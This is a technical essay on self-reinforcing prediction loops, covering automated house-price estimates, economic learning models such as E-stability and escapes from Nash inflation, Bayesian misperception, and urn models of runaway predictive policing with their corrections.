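People end up relying slightly too much on the less accurate algorithm and completely on the more accurate one, so prices have smaller errors with the less accurate algorithm. With that algorithm, reliance is 0.28 and the error variance of prices is 0.83H, compared with 0.80H at the correct weight and H if nobody had an estimate. With the more accurate algorithm, the error variance would be 0.67H at the correct weight, but it is 2H at total reliance.

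The threshold is r = 4 because at half reliance (w = ½) the measured error is a quarter of its starting value. People give an algorithm half the weight when it appears exactly as accurate as they are, with a measured error of H. If the measured error started at 5H, it is now 1.25H, so the algorithm still looks worse than the seller and reliance falls back. If it started at 3H, it is now 0.75H, so the algorithm looks better than the seller and reliance rises further, which makes the algorithm look better still. Reliance runs away for the more accurate algorithm because its measured error has less far to fall before it drops below H.

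For r above 4 there are two moderate equilibria, the solutions of r·w(1 − w) = 1. At r = 5 they are 0.28 and 0.72. Near either one, a small change in w changes the next w by 2w times as much, so the equilibrium below one half is stable and the one above it is an unstable tipping point. If an advertising campaign pushed reliance from 0.28 to 0.75, reliance would keep rising toward 1, even with the less accurate algorithm. Total reliance is stable for every r. For example, if w is 0.99 and r is 5, the measured error is 0.0005H and the next w is 0.9995.

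If A is below H, total reliance (w = 1) still makes prices more accurate than they would be without any estimates. In this illustration, algorithms are harmful, meaning they run away from w = 0 and leave prices less accurate than before, when A is between H and 3H. The harmful range is wider in Malik and Manzoor's own model, from H/6 to about 3.8H, because sale prices there would have been much more accurate without the algorithm.

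### The assumptions behind the runaway

The runaway depends above all on people taking the measured error at face value. Malik and Manzoor also consider sellers who know the loop exists and can work out A. In the illustration, these sellers would use the correct weight from the first round onward. A company that knew w could publish a corrected error by dividing M by (1 − w)² and subtracting H. A company could also measure A + H directly from sales in which nobody had seen an estimate.

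People must also respond fully to the measured error, and real sellers don't seem to. Malik and Manzoor cite surveys that put homeowners' valuation errors at 5% to 16%, while the Zestimate's measured error has been around 4%. Under their rule, reliance should be about 0.6 or higher, but they measured an average of 0.15. They suggest multiplying the rule by a factor below 1 to account for people who never look at the estimate or who discount it.

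Reliance depends heavily on this factor. In the illustration with r = 3, reliance settles at 0.16 when the factor is 0.5, which is close to the measured value, at 0.36 when it is 0.8, which is nearly the correct weight, and at 0.82 when it is 0.9. Modest general distrust is therefore enough to prevent the runaway, but the same market could move from sensible to near-total reliance if slightly more people began to use the estimates. Today's low reliance is weak evidence about what would happen in that case.

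The two errors are also probably correlated, since sellers and algorithms both use the sale prices of neighbouring homes. If the correlation is 0.3, the algorithm with A = 4H starts with a measured error of 3.8H instead of 5H and runs away. Yet the correct weight on its estimate falls from 0.20 to 0.11, because the estimate gives the seller less new information.

Finally, H is constant in both models. Sellers who can look up an estimate may put less effort into valuing their homes, which would increase H. Even if A stays the same, the algorithm with A = 4H has a moderate equilibrium only as long as H rises by no more than a third, which is a rise of about 15% in the seller's typical error. If H rises further, this algorithm runs away too.

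### Noise in choices

Random error in the algorithm stabilizes this loop, as long as people can see the error. If the company added random errors with variance 2H to the more accurate estimates, r would rise from 3 to 5 and reliance would stop at 0.28. The error variance of prices would be 0.83H instead of 2H.

Noise can also enter when people choose what to do. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, studied people who usually pick the option with the higher payoff but sometimes pick the other. In the simplest case there are two options, and each becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Let m be the share choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, and let k be how sharply people respond to a difference in payoff, so a low k means noisy choices. The lead in the next round is

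m(next) = tanh(k·m/2)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Near an even split, each round multiplies the lead by k/2. At k = 1.5, a 60–40 split shrinks to 57–43 and then to 56–44, and it keeps shrinking towards an even split. At k = 3, the same split grows until 93% of people choose the first option, and if the second option had started ahead, 93% would have chosen that one. Below k = 2 the even split is the only equilibrium and every starting point leads to it. Above 2 the outcome depends on who was ahead at the start.

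Wang proved that a threshold of this form guarantees a single stable equilibrium for any number of options, if payoffs depend linearly on the shares. The standard guarantee had covered only values up to half that threshold. In this model too, noise leads some people to choose the worse option. At k = 1.5, about 18% do so even when the other option is better by a full unit of payoff and popularity plays no part.

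*Learning Whom to Trust* (Bontemps and Banerjee, 2026) models a loop closer to the housing one, because the weight people give to others' choices changes with how reliable those choices look. Simulated people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown chances of a reward. Each person builds up evidence for one option over the other, with random fluctuations, and chooses once the evidence reaches a fixed level. Strong evidence and a quick decision make her confident, even if the evidence points to the worse option, and others give more weight to a confident choice.

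Small leads die out if the weight on other people's choices is below

noise variance / (sensitivity × decision level × baseline confidence)

Sensitivity is how strongly a difference in value pulls the evidence one way, and baseline confidence is the confidence of someone with no preference. With the default settings the threshold is 1/(6 × 1 × 0.25), or 0.67. More noise raises the threshold directly, as in Wang's model, but it also raises baseline confidence, which lowers the threshold. Baseline confidence rises because noisier evidence reaches the decision level sooner, and the model treats quick decisions as confident ones. Doubling the size of the fluctuations would raise the threshold to 2.67 if baseline confidence stayed the same, but the threshold rises only to 1.67. If confidence depended more steeply on decision time, more noise could lower the threshold. With the exponent for decision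 time at 2 instead of 1, raising the noise variance from 0.5 to 1 lowers the threshold from 2.17 to 1.67.

In the simulations, moderate social influence helped people find the better option, but strong influence could lock everyone into the worse one. Compared with learning alone, social influence reduced the reward that 400 people missed by not always choosing the better option from about 7,400 to 450 in a favourable case, and increased it from about 4,800 to 12,000 in an unfavourable one. Early wrong choices were common enough and made confidently enough to spread, with an average confidence of 0.73 compared with 0.98 for correct ones. Bontemps and Banerjee then removed parts of the model one at a time, in a setting where 83% of runs ended with nearly everyone choosing the worse option. When everyone's choices counted equally, whatever their confidence, the figure was still 73%, so confidence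 made the problem worse but was not its main cause. Confidence also helped people correct themselves, because confident people learned more from disappointing results. When the researchers removed that effect, 99% of runs ended with nearly everyone choosing the worse option. They have not fitted the model to any real group, so these percentages apply only to the chosen settings.

Noise in how people choose usually stabilizes a feedback loop, because it weakens their response to whichever option is already ahead. Noise in what they learn about the options can mislead them, because the loop may preserve an early accident and make it look well supported. In the housing model, the algorithm's error has both effects. At low reliance, most of it shows up in the measured error and discourages people from relying on the estimates, but at high reliance it has become part of the sale prices, so comparing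 prices with estimates can't reveal it. The seller's error only makes the problem worse, because it raises reliance even when people can see exactly how large it is.

### Accurate advice and shared knowledge

In the housing model, people rely too much on the estimates because they overrate them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a loop that can do damage even when the advice is accurate and everyone knows how accurate it is. In this model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can bear. People acquire both through the same effort, and a little of what each person learns adds to the community's general knowledge. AI advice about a person's own situation replaces part of the benefit of that effort, so the person studies less.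 That is sensible for the individual, who doesn't take into account that others will have less to learn from.

Effort is more worthwhile when general knowledge is high, so a decline in knowledge can reduce effort and cause further decline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a community loses a third of its general knowledge K each round and that people's effort adds 1, so K settles at 3. People make the effort only if K(1 − q) is above 1.2, where q is the share of the benefit that AI advice already provides. Without AI, they continue as long as K is above 1.2. At q = 0.5, K has to be above 2.4. The community can stay at 3, but if a shock reduces K to 2, people stop making the effort and K falls towards zero. At q = 0.7, K would have to be above 4, so people stop at once and K falls from 3 to 2, 1.33, 0.89 and so on towards zero.

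Acemoglu and colleagues found the same pattern in their full model, provided that people readily reduce their effort when advice improves. As the AI becomes more accurate, collapse becomes possible from a wider range of starting points, and beyond a certain accuracy it becomes inevitable. Better advice increases welfare only up to a point, so the best accuracy for society is below the maximum. They suggest that regulators could deliberately make the advice less precise. This is the same remedy as adding random errors to house-price estimates, but its purpose is to keep people learning rather than to keep the measured error accurate. Better ways of sharing what people learn also help, and have no such drawback.

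The result depends on people learning about their own situation and about the world together. If they could separate the two completely, AI could take over one without affecting the other. Acemoglu and colleagues also allowed AI systems to generate some general knowledge themselves. Knowledge then falls to a low level instead of zero, unless this AI-generated knowledge can perfectly replace human effort, in which case the argument no longer applies. As evidence that the effect may already be under way, they cite studies in which people contributed less to the programming site Stack Overflow and to Wikipedia after they began to use ChatGPT. The studies do not show that knowledge is heading for collapse.

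Such a loop can limit itself. AI systems learn from what people produce, so if people produce less or repeat the system's output, the advice may get worse and people may go back to relying on themselves. This doesn't happen in the collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, because the advice about each person's situation stays good while general knowledge disappears. It does happen in the housing model if sellers know the algorithm's true error. Malik and Manzoor note that a rise in reliance would then increase the error, which would in turn reduce reliance.

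But people have to be able to see the decline. Suppose, in the two-error illustration, that adoption damages the data so that A rises linearly with w, from H with no reliance to 4H with total reliance. Sellers who know A settle at a reliance of one third, where A is 2H, but sellers who see only the difference between estimates and sale prices move to total reliance. The algorithm's error variance is then four times its starting value, while the difference between its estimates and sale prices is zero.

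## Theory: how noise and scarce variation change the outcome

A company fits each new model to a limited number of sales, so every retraining adds a random error of its own. The one-number rule becomes

x(next) = s + b·x + noise

where the noise is the sampling error in retraining, with an average of zero and a variance of v. A new error arrives every round, so even a stable loop never comes completely to rest.

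### How feedback magnifies noise

Each round multiplies the estimate's distance from equilibrium by b and adds a new error. The new error is unrelated to the old distance, so the variances add, and the next variance is b² times the current one plus v. In the long run the variance V is the same from one round to the next, so V = b²V + v, which gives

V = v/(1 − b²)

for any b between −1 and 1. This is 1.33v at b = 0.5, 5.26v at 0.9 and 50.25v at 0.99. If the sampling error in one round is typically $1,000, the estimate is typically $1,150, $2,300 or $7,100 away from its equilibrium.

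Errors also last longer when b is high. At b = 0.99, a deviation takes 69 rounds to halve. A company that retrained its model every week could overvalue homes for more than a year because of a few unlucky samples, and on a chart the error would look like a market trend.

At b = 1 the formula has no finite value, and the rule becomes x(next) = x + s + noise, which is a random walk with drift s. After T rounds the estimate has moved by T·s on average, with variance T·v. If s is zero, as under total reliance, errors of $1,000 a round typically move the estimate $10,000 from its starting point in 100 rounds, and nothing pulls it back. If s is $100, the drift over those 100 rounds is also $10,000. Over 10,000 rounds the drift is $1 million, while the random movement is only about $100,000.

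When b is above 1, noise determines whether the estimate runs upward or downward. At b = 1.1, an estimate that starts exactly at the equilibrium is equally likely to be above or below it after 50 rounds, and its distance from it is typically 256 times the sampling error of one round. Errors in the first ten rounds account for 85% of the variance in the estimate at round 50.

The company can reduce v by collecting more sales before each retraining, but at b = 0.99 it would need 50 times as many to cancel the magnification. A penalty like Hardt's also reduces the variance, to v/((1 + δ)² − b²). At b = 0.99, a penalty of δ = 0.1 lowers it from 50v to about 4v. However, the penalty also lowers the equilibrium from 100s to 9s, so it suits a platform that only needs a ranking.

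A third method is to average several late models. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) gives a procedure with a guarantee. With 10,000 observations in total and a contraction ratio b of 0.9, the learner would use 56 observations a round, discard roughly the first 88 models and average the next 88. The squared error is then of the order of 1/((1 − b)²n), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the total number of observations. An ordinary average has an error of the order of 1/n, so when b is 0.9 the learner needs about a hundred times as much data for the same accuracy. The error is larger because the equilibrium is s/(1 − b), so any error in measuring s is also divided by 1 − b.

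### Averaging over all past data

So far the company has fitted each model only to data gathered since the last deployment. It could instead use all the data it has ever collected. For a single number, the estimate is then the average of all past outcomes, and the update after round t is

x(next) = x + (outcome − x)/t

The step size, 1/t, is the share of the latest surprise that the learner acts on. Full retraining has a step size of 1.

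Economists have studied this kind of learner since the 1980s, because prices depend on what people expect them to be. The QuantEcon lecture *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* includes a model that Bray published in 1982. Farmers decide how much to plant by forecasting the price, and the actual price is s + b·forecast + noise. Here b is negative, because a high forecast leads to more planting, which lowers the price. The farmers use the average of past prices as their forecast, as if prices came from a fixed process, but their changing forecasts keep altering that process.

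If b is −2 and s is 300, the equilibrium is 100. Starting from 120 with no noise, full retraining gives 60, 180, −60, 420 and so on, in ever wider swings. Averaging gives 60, then 120 (the average of 60 and 180), then 100, where it stays. With averaging, the update in round t multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − (1 − b)/t, which is 1 − 3/t here. This factor is −2 in the first round, −0.5 in the second and zero in the third. For other values of b the estimate may never land exactly on the equilibrium, but the steps eventually become too small to overshoot badly.

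The general argument replaces the updates with a differential equation. When t is large, each step is tiny, and over many steps the noise averages out. What remains is the average push, s + b·x − x. If one measures time τ by adding up the step sizes, so that τ is 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on up to 1/t, or roughly the logarithm of t, the estimate follows

dx/dτ = s + b·x − x

The right-hand side equals −(1 − b) times the distance from equilibrium, so it points back towards equilibrium whenever b is below 1, however negative. In continuous time the outcome responds to every small movement of the forecast. The correction therefore weakens as the forecast approaches equilibrium, and the forecast can't overshoot.

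Marcet and Sargent used this method in 1989 for models with many coefficients, and Evans and Honkapohja later turned it into a general test called E-stability. The test is based on how the fitted coefficients respond to the deployed ones near the equilibrium. An equilibrium passes if the eigenvalues of this response, which play the role of b, all have real parts below 1. The contraction condition for full retraining is stricter because it also limits how strongly the data may respond in the opposite direction.

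*Social learning and expectational stability* (Evans and McGough, 2023) states the result for forecasts of a single number. The forecasts converge with probability one if b is below 1 and with probability zero if b is above 1. The step sizes must add up to infinity so that the learner can reach the equilibrium from any starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the noise dies out. Steps of 1/t meet both conditions.

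QuantEcon explains that in larger models the theorem also requires the estimates to stay out of any region where the economy itself would explode. Theorists often ensure this by resetting any estimate that leaves a permitted range. Even in the one-number case, the error can grow before it shrinks. At b = −20, the first ten updates multiply the initial error by about 185,000 before later updates remove it.

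Averaging also helps models with many parameters. Farina and Perdomo note that the 2020 guarantee for retraining on finite samples required exponentially more data as the number of parameters grew. They avoid this by mixing all the models a learner has deployed, each fitted to all the data available at the time.

### Why averaging is slow near b = 1

In the solution of the differential equation, the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(1 − b). The table compares the two methods without noise.

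| b | Full retraining: rounds to halve the distance | Averaging: growth in past data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | never | 1.3 times |
| 0 | 1 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 7 | 1,024 times |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10³⁰ times |

When b is close to 1, outcomes follow the forecast closely, so each surprise contains little evidence that the forecast is wrong, and averaging corrects it only slightly. At b = 0.9, 37% of the starting error remains after 10,000 rounds. When b is below 0.5, the error falls with the square root of the amount of data, as in ordinary statistics, but above 0.5 early mistakes fade more slowly than the noise does, so noise is no longer the main problem.

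*Slow Learning* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen, 2026) derived the speed of convergence for a large class of economic models and also found that learning is slower where beliefs are more self-fulfilling. In empirically plausible versions of standard models, convergence was so slow that assuming people had already reached the equilibrium could be misleading. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) warns that the convergence theorems hold only as time goes to infinity. It adds that Sargent liked such algorithms as a way to choose between equilibria but had reservations about them as accounts of how beliefs change in real time.

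Slowness can also hide instability. At b = 1.1, a learner that averages moves away from equilibrium so gradually that the distance doubles only when the data have grown about a thousandfold. Evans and McGough found an even more misleading case in "social learning", where simulated forecasters copy whichever forecasts would have had the smallest average error over the whole of history. Earlier simulations had suggested that social learning was stable in an economy where ordinary averaging was not. Evans and McGough proved, in a simpler model, that the same condition determines whether each is stable in the long run. In the original economy, the instability did not show up even in extremely long simulations, because a few new outcomes barely change a long history.

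### Constant steps

Averaging also makes the learner less and less able to respond to real change. If the stable signal s shifts after 1,000 rounds and b is 0.9, the estimate takes about a million rounds to move halfway to its new equilibrium. A learner can avoid this by keeping the step at a constant size g, so that old data gradually lose their weight. A company that trains only on the last year's sales does something similar.

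Each round then multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − (1 − b)g and adds noise of variance g²v. The same calculation as before gives a long-run variance of

g·v/((1 − b)(2 − (1 − b)g))

Here are the results for b = 0.9.

| Step size | Long-run variance | Rounds to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full retraining) | 5.26v | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.50v | 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.05v | 693 |
| 1/t (averaging) | falls to zero | grows without limit |

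Small steps therefore reduce the noise but slow learning, and no constant step removes the noise entirely. The fluctuating forecasts also make outcomes more variable. With a step of 0.1, the variance of outcomes is 41% higher than if the forecast stayed at its equilibrium. Small steps also prevent overshooting. For example, a learner with b = −2 is stable at any step below ⅔. But a loop with b above 1 runs away at any constant step, however small.

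### Escapes from a stable equilibrium

In the linear rule, the pull back to equilibrium is proportional to the distance from it, so a run of unlucky draws causes only a temporary deviation. If the pull depends on what the learner has recently observed, however, noise can push a constant-step learner out of a stable equilibrium. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002) showed this in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, using a model of a government that sets inflation.

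QuantEcon's lecture *Escaping Nash Inflation* describes a model in which only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment, but the government believes that any higher inflation does. The public expects whatever inflation the government plans, so average unemployment is the same under any plan (5% in the lecture's example). Actual inflation misses the plan by about 0.3 percentage points, and each point of unplanned inflation reduces unemployment by one point. The government regresses unemployment on inflation, updating its estimates with a constant step size, and then plans inflation to keep both low.

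In equilibrium, the government believes that unemployment equals 10 minus inflation. Given this belief, its best plan is 5% inflation, and unemployment averages 5%, as predicted. The small misses also fit the believed slope, because an extra 0.3 points of inflation does go with 0.3 points less unemployment. The government is wrong only about policies it never tries. It believes that zero inflation would raise unemployment to 10%, but unemployment would stay at 5%.

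This equilibrium is stable on average. An escape begins when, by chance, inflation comes out above plan several times when unemployment is unusually high, or below plan when unemployment is low. Inflation now seems less useful for lowering unemployment, so the government plans a little less of it, say 4%, and unemployment doesn't rise. Because inflation had varied so little before, the regression gives these unusual observations a lot of weight, and inflation seems less useful still. The escape ends with inflation near zero. There, the small misses gradually lead the government to believe again that inflation lowers unemployment, and inflation climbs back towards 5%.

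Cho and colleagues derived one differential equation for the return to equilibrium and another for the most likely escape route. In their theory, the average wait for an escape grows exponentially as the step size shrinks, so escapes are rare when steps are very small. But QuantEcon found that escapes are common at the step sizes economists normally use. The average wait rose only from 16 periods at a step of 0.1 to about 400 at 0.005, and all the simulated escapes went towards low inflation. In a run of 20,000 periods with a step of 0.02, planned inflation was above 4% only a tenth of the time, so the equilibrium is a poor guide to where this government usually is, even though it passes the E-stability test.

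Here the escape leads to a better outcome, because the accident creates an experiment that the government would never have chosen to run. According to QuantEcon, how long the better outcome lasts depends on what the government assumes in advance about how its coefficients drift. In two earlier sets of simulations, by Sims and Chung, governments with different assumptions escaped once and then stayed near zero inflation. *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation* shows that some of these assumptions produce cycles even in a model that passes the E-stability test.

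### Learners that choose their own data

Proofs that learning converges usually assume that the data vary enough. Hardt's result for a platform that takes one small step after each observation, for example, requires every deployed model to produce data that vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This matters because, as the inflation model shows, a learner that always does nearly the same thing can't find out what would happen if it did something else.

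One might expect this problem to disappear if the learner has the right model and reasons perfectly. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, proved that it generally doesn't. Their decision-maker repeatedly chooses x and observes

y = α + βx + noise

where the intercept α and the slope β are unknown (this β has nothing to do with the smoothness of a loss function). In their main example x is the size of an advertising campaign and y is sales. The advertiser knows that the relationship is a straight line with normally distributed noise. She starts with a prior belief that rules out no values of α and β, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each period she maximises expected sales minus a cost of x²/2, which means setting x equal to her current estimate of the slope.

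Suppose the true values are α = 10 and β = 10. The best campaign size is 10, with sales of 110 and a profit of 60. If the advertiser comes to believe that sales are 26 + 8x, she chooses 8 and expects sales of 90. Average sales are indeed 90, because 10 + 10 × 8 = 90. She makes a profit of 58, and she can't learn from further sales at that size that both of her numbers are wrong.

Such a state is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo (2016) introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. The action is the best one given the belief, and no other belief that the learner considers possible fits the data from that action better. This equilibrium resembles a performatively stable model, which is optimal for the data that its own use produces. The advertiser has a curve of these equilibria. Each slope z within the permitted range of campaigns has an equilibrium with an intercept of 10 + 10z −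 z², but only the belief with z = 10 is true.

Such equilibria exist, but she may not end up in one. Noisy sales keep changing her estimate of the slope and therefore her campaign, and data from two different campaigns are enough in principle to separate the slope from the intercept. The outcome depends on whether her campaigns keep varying. Her information about the slope grows by roughly the square of the gap between the new campaign and the average of the earlier ones. When the gap is small, the next sales figure adds little information about the slope, so her estimate and her next campaign barely change.

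Each gap is approximately the previous gap times a random factor that averages 1. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. One round of each leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original gap, so over many rounds the gap almost certainly shrinks towards zero. As information accumulates, the factor stays closer to 1 and the gap shrinks more slowly. Kaji and colleagues proved that the gaps still shrink fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so the advertiser never collects enough information to learn the slope.

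For almost every pair of true values, the advertiser's estimate settles on a wrong slope with probability one, and she could work this out before she started. In a simulation, 2,000 advertisers began with the same prior, centred on the truth, and differed only by chance. After 5,000 periods, their estimates had almost stopped changing, with 56% overestimating their baseline sales and underestimating the effect of advertising, and 44% doing the opposite.

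However, "wrong" covers errors of any size, so even an estimate of 9.99 would count. In this example the lost profit is half the square of the error in the slope, so an error of 2 costs only 2 out of 60. The advertiser also remains uncertain about the slope, and if the truth was drawn from her prior, her final uncertainty correctly measures how wrong she may be. More worryingly, a learner who starts out confident and close to a wrong equilibrium can stay near it forever with probability arbitrarily close to one, even though she never ruled out the truth.

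### When the result fails

The theorem requires the action to change smoothly with beliefs when the learner is nearly certain. It also requires transversality, which means that a revision of beliefs changes the action even if the predicted result of the current action stays the same. For example, the advertiser could raise her estimate of the slope and lower her estimate of the intercept so that she predicts the same sales as before for her current campaign. Data from that campaign can't show whether this revision is right, but the revision would still change her action because her choice depends only on the slope.

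Responding to beliefs gets in the way of learning because it shrinks the gap between the campaign and its past average. A chance revision can move the campaign close to that average, and the data are then too weak to move it far away again.

A firm that aims for a fixed target doesn't meet the condition. If it always chooses the campaign it predicts will bring in sales of 100, a revision that leaves predicted sales unchanged also leaves the campaign unchanged. For such a rule, Kaji and colleagues proved that a learner whose prior is concentrated around the truth learns the slope with probability close to one. Its adjustments also shrink, but so slowly that the sum of their squares grows without limit. But a rule that stops responding altogether does no better than the advertiser's. If she thinks it is worth spending more on advertising than her cap allows, she spends the maximum every time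 and learns only what sales are at the cap.

The proof covers a single learner in an unchanging, linear world where all the data come from the learner's own actions. Outside data, compulsory experiments, competitors' moves or natural variation could each change the conclusion, and a real advertiser usually encounters some of these. The result applies more directly to an automated system that maximises each period's return and learns only from its own records.

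### Patient learners and wrong models

The advertiser maximises only this period's profit, so she ignores the value of information. A more far-sighted advertiser might sometimes try an unusual campaign to learn from it. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that she still ends up with a wrong slope for almost every pair of true values, as long as she values future profit even slightly less than present profit. Once she is fairly sure of her beliefs, a small experiment would lose her little profit, but she would also learn too little from it to keep experimenting.

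They illustrated this with simulated advertisers who valued each period's profit 40% less than the previous period's. The true slope was 1. After 1,000 periods, the median estimate was 0.53 among advertisers who started at 0.5 and 1.36 among those who started at 1.5. Of those given a third starting belief, some settled near a wrong slope while others kept learning.

Under the paper's conditions, any strategy with a real chance of learning the true slope is suboptimal for someone who discounts the future, so it can be rational to remain wrong about it. The exception is an infinitely patient learner, who cares only about long-run average profit and can experiment often enough to learn the slope but rarely enough that the average cost per period falls to zero. The result therefore doesn't contradict the well-known guarantees for algorithms that keep experimenting, because those guarantees are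 about long-run average performance.

Those guarantees normally assume that the truth is among the models the learner considers. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) examines what happens when it isn't. The learner uses Thompson sampling, a common method that draws a model at random according to current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Suppose a firm has two models of demand, both wrong, and one recommends a high price while the other recommends a low one.

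If each model fits better than the other at the price it recommends, the firm eventually settles on one of them by chance, and may charge the worse price forever. If each model fits worse at its own price, the firm keeps switching. When it uses the high-price model, it charges the high price, the resulting sales fit the other model better, and it switches back. Prices then keep fluctuating although demand never changes, and more data don't stop this. If one model fits better at both prices, the firm adopts it, even though it may recommend the less profitable price. Dai and colleagues also analyzed larger sets of models. Under mild symmetry assumptions, endless switching among all the models becomes harder to sustain as their number grows, so the learner more often settles on one model or a small group.

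## Simulation: policing, recommendation, pricing and tutoring

A police department that sends patrols wherever earlier patrols found crime has the same problem as the advertiser who learns only from her own campaigns. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modeled this problem as draws from an urn, which they could solve exactly, and then ran simulations based on records from Oakland, California.

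### Patrols drawn from an urn

One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. It adds another ball of the same colour only if the officer finds a crime. The department learns nothing that day about the other district. The goal is for each district to receive patrols in proportion to its crime.

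If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A longer history, represented by more balls at the start, keeps the share closer to its starting value. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the final share of red averages 61.6% and is typically within 1.5 points of that. The department would go on sending about 62% of its patrols to A because of a difference in old records. As in the one-number rule with b = 1 and s = 0, nothing pulls the estimate towards the truth.

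Ensign and colleagues proved that if the officer's chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share of the patrols tends to 100% with probability one. When the urn is evenly split, B gets half the visits but 52.4% of the new balls. Its share of the urn therefore rises, so it gets more than half of the later visits and an even larger share of the later balls. B's share has equilibria only at 0 and 100%, and the one at 0 is unstable.

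The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes. Ignoring chance, the ratio of B's balls to A's grows only as the eleventh root of B's count. From an even split, B's records have to grow 2,048-fold before B gets two thirds of the patrols, and about 31-billion-fold before it gets 90%. In practice, when crime rates are this close, the old records and the luck of the early draws matter much more than the eventual outcome.

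### Crimes that residents report

Residents also call the police, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues therefore added reports from both districts to the urn every day. Let q be the weight on these reports and 1 − q the weight on crimes that patrols find. B's share x stops changing when it equals B's share of the new balls:

x = (11(1 − q)x + 11q) / ((1 − q)(10 + x) + 21q)

The table gives the solution for several weights and the same calculation for two Oakland districts with an estimated 2.82 and 3.69 drug crimes a day.

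| Weight on residents' reports | Patrols to the busier district, 10% v 11% | Patrols to the busier district, 2.82 v 3.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 97% |
| 10% | 62% | 78% |
| 50% | 54% | 60% |
| 100% (correct share) | 52% | 57% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that residents' reports reduce the distortion but do not remove it, and that the distortion is larger where crime rates differ more, which is where a forecast would be most useful. But because the reports act as a stable signal, giving them any weight replaces the runaway with a stable equilibrium. At equal weights, that equilibrium is only a few points off.

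This assumes that residents of both districts report the same fraction of crimes. Suppose instead that crime is equal and patrols find it equally often, but people in A report half as much of it as people in B. The urn then settles with a third of the patrols in A, however small the weight on reports, because the patrol data alone do not shift the split in either direction. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bias in a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. They generated artificial crimes and deleted some to match each district's reporting rate. The forecasts then placed fewer hotspots in districts where people report less, whatever the true amount of crime.

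### The Oakland simulations

The Oakland figures come from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which used a national health survey and a synthetic population to estimate where the city's drug users live. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, yet police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The paper then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts, to the police records. In this algorithm, each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same place, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Police following its forecasts would have patrolled Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents' neighbourhoods.

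That result involves no feedback, because the forecasts never changed the records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols on each day of 2011, and used the enlarged records for later forecasts. The gap in predicted rates between targeted places and the rest then grew wider than it did without the extra crimes.

Some critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that the feedback result doesn't depend on where drug users live (*FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a group that analyses data for human-rights investigations). The result does depend on the 20%, which is an assumption about how officers behave. The Markup (2021) also pointed out that the study used the published algorithm but none of the predictions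 PredPol had given to police.

Ensign and colleagues compared the district with the most records (609) with the runner-up (379), and then with a randomly chosen district that had only 7. If patrols were allocated in proportion to estimated drug use, the top district would get 56.7% of them in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. They ran the urn model 1,000 times for 1,000 days each, giving every ball a 1% chance of removal per day to imitate PredPol's limited training window. When they updated the urn only with crimes found by patrols, the top district ended up with all of the patrols in both comparisons. When they also included residents' reports at equal weight, its share settled above the correct level, at about 60% in the first comparison and 66% in the second, according to the formula.

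Forgetting speeds up the runaway. Balls last 100 days on average, so the urn holds a few hundred at a time and each new crime counts for more than it would if the record kept growing. Forgetting can also make a mistake permanent. Once the last ball of a colour is gone, no patrol goes to that district again unless a resident's report puts a ball back. By bad luck, this can happen to the district with more crime.

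They also ran 300 year-long simulations of the PredPol algorithm itself, refitting it every day to the previous 180 days of data. Its forecasts varied widely between runs and didn't approach the correct shares.

### Correcting the update

The remedy is for the department to draw a second ball after the officer finds a crime, and to record the crime only if the two balls differ in colour. If 90% of the balls are red, the department discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. With p as the share of red balls, the chance of adding a red ball is p × A's crime rate × (1 − p), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − p) × B's crime rate × p. New balls are therefore added in proportion to the crime rates, whatever the current split. A department using PredPol could apply the correction without changing the algorithm, by filtering the data in this way before training. In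 the simulations, the corrected urns approached the right shares and the corrected PredPol forecasts fluctuated around them.

The correction works most slowly when patrols are already most uneven. If two districts have equal crime and patrols are split 90 to 10, the department keeps 18% of the crimes it finds, but at 99 to 1 it keeps only 2%. The department also has to know how likely it was to choose each district, which is difficult if commanders sometimes override the forecast.

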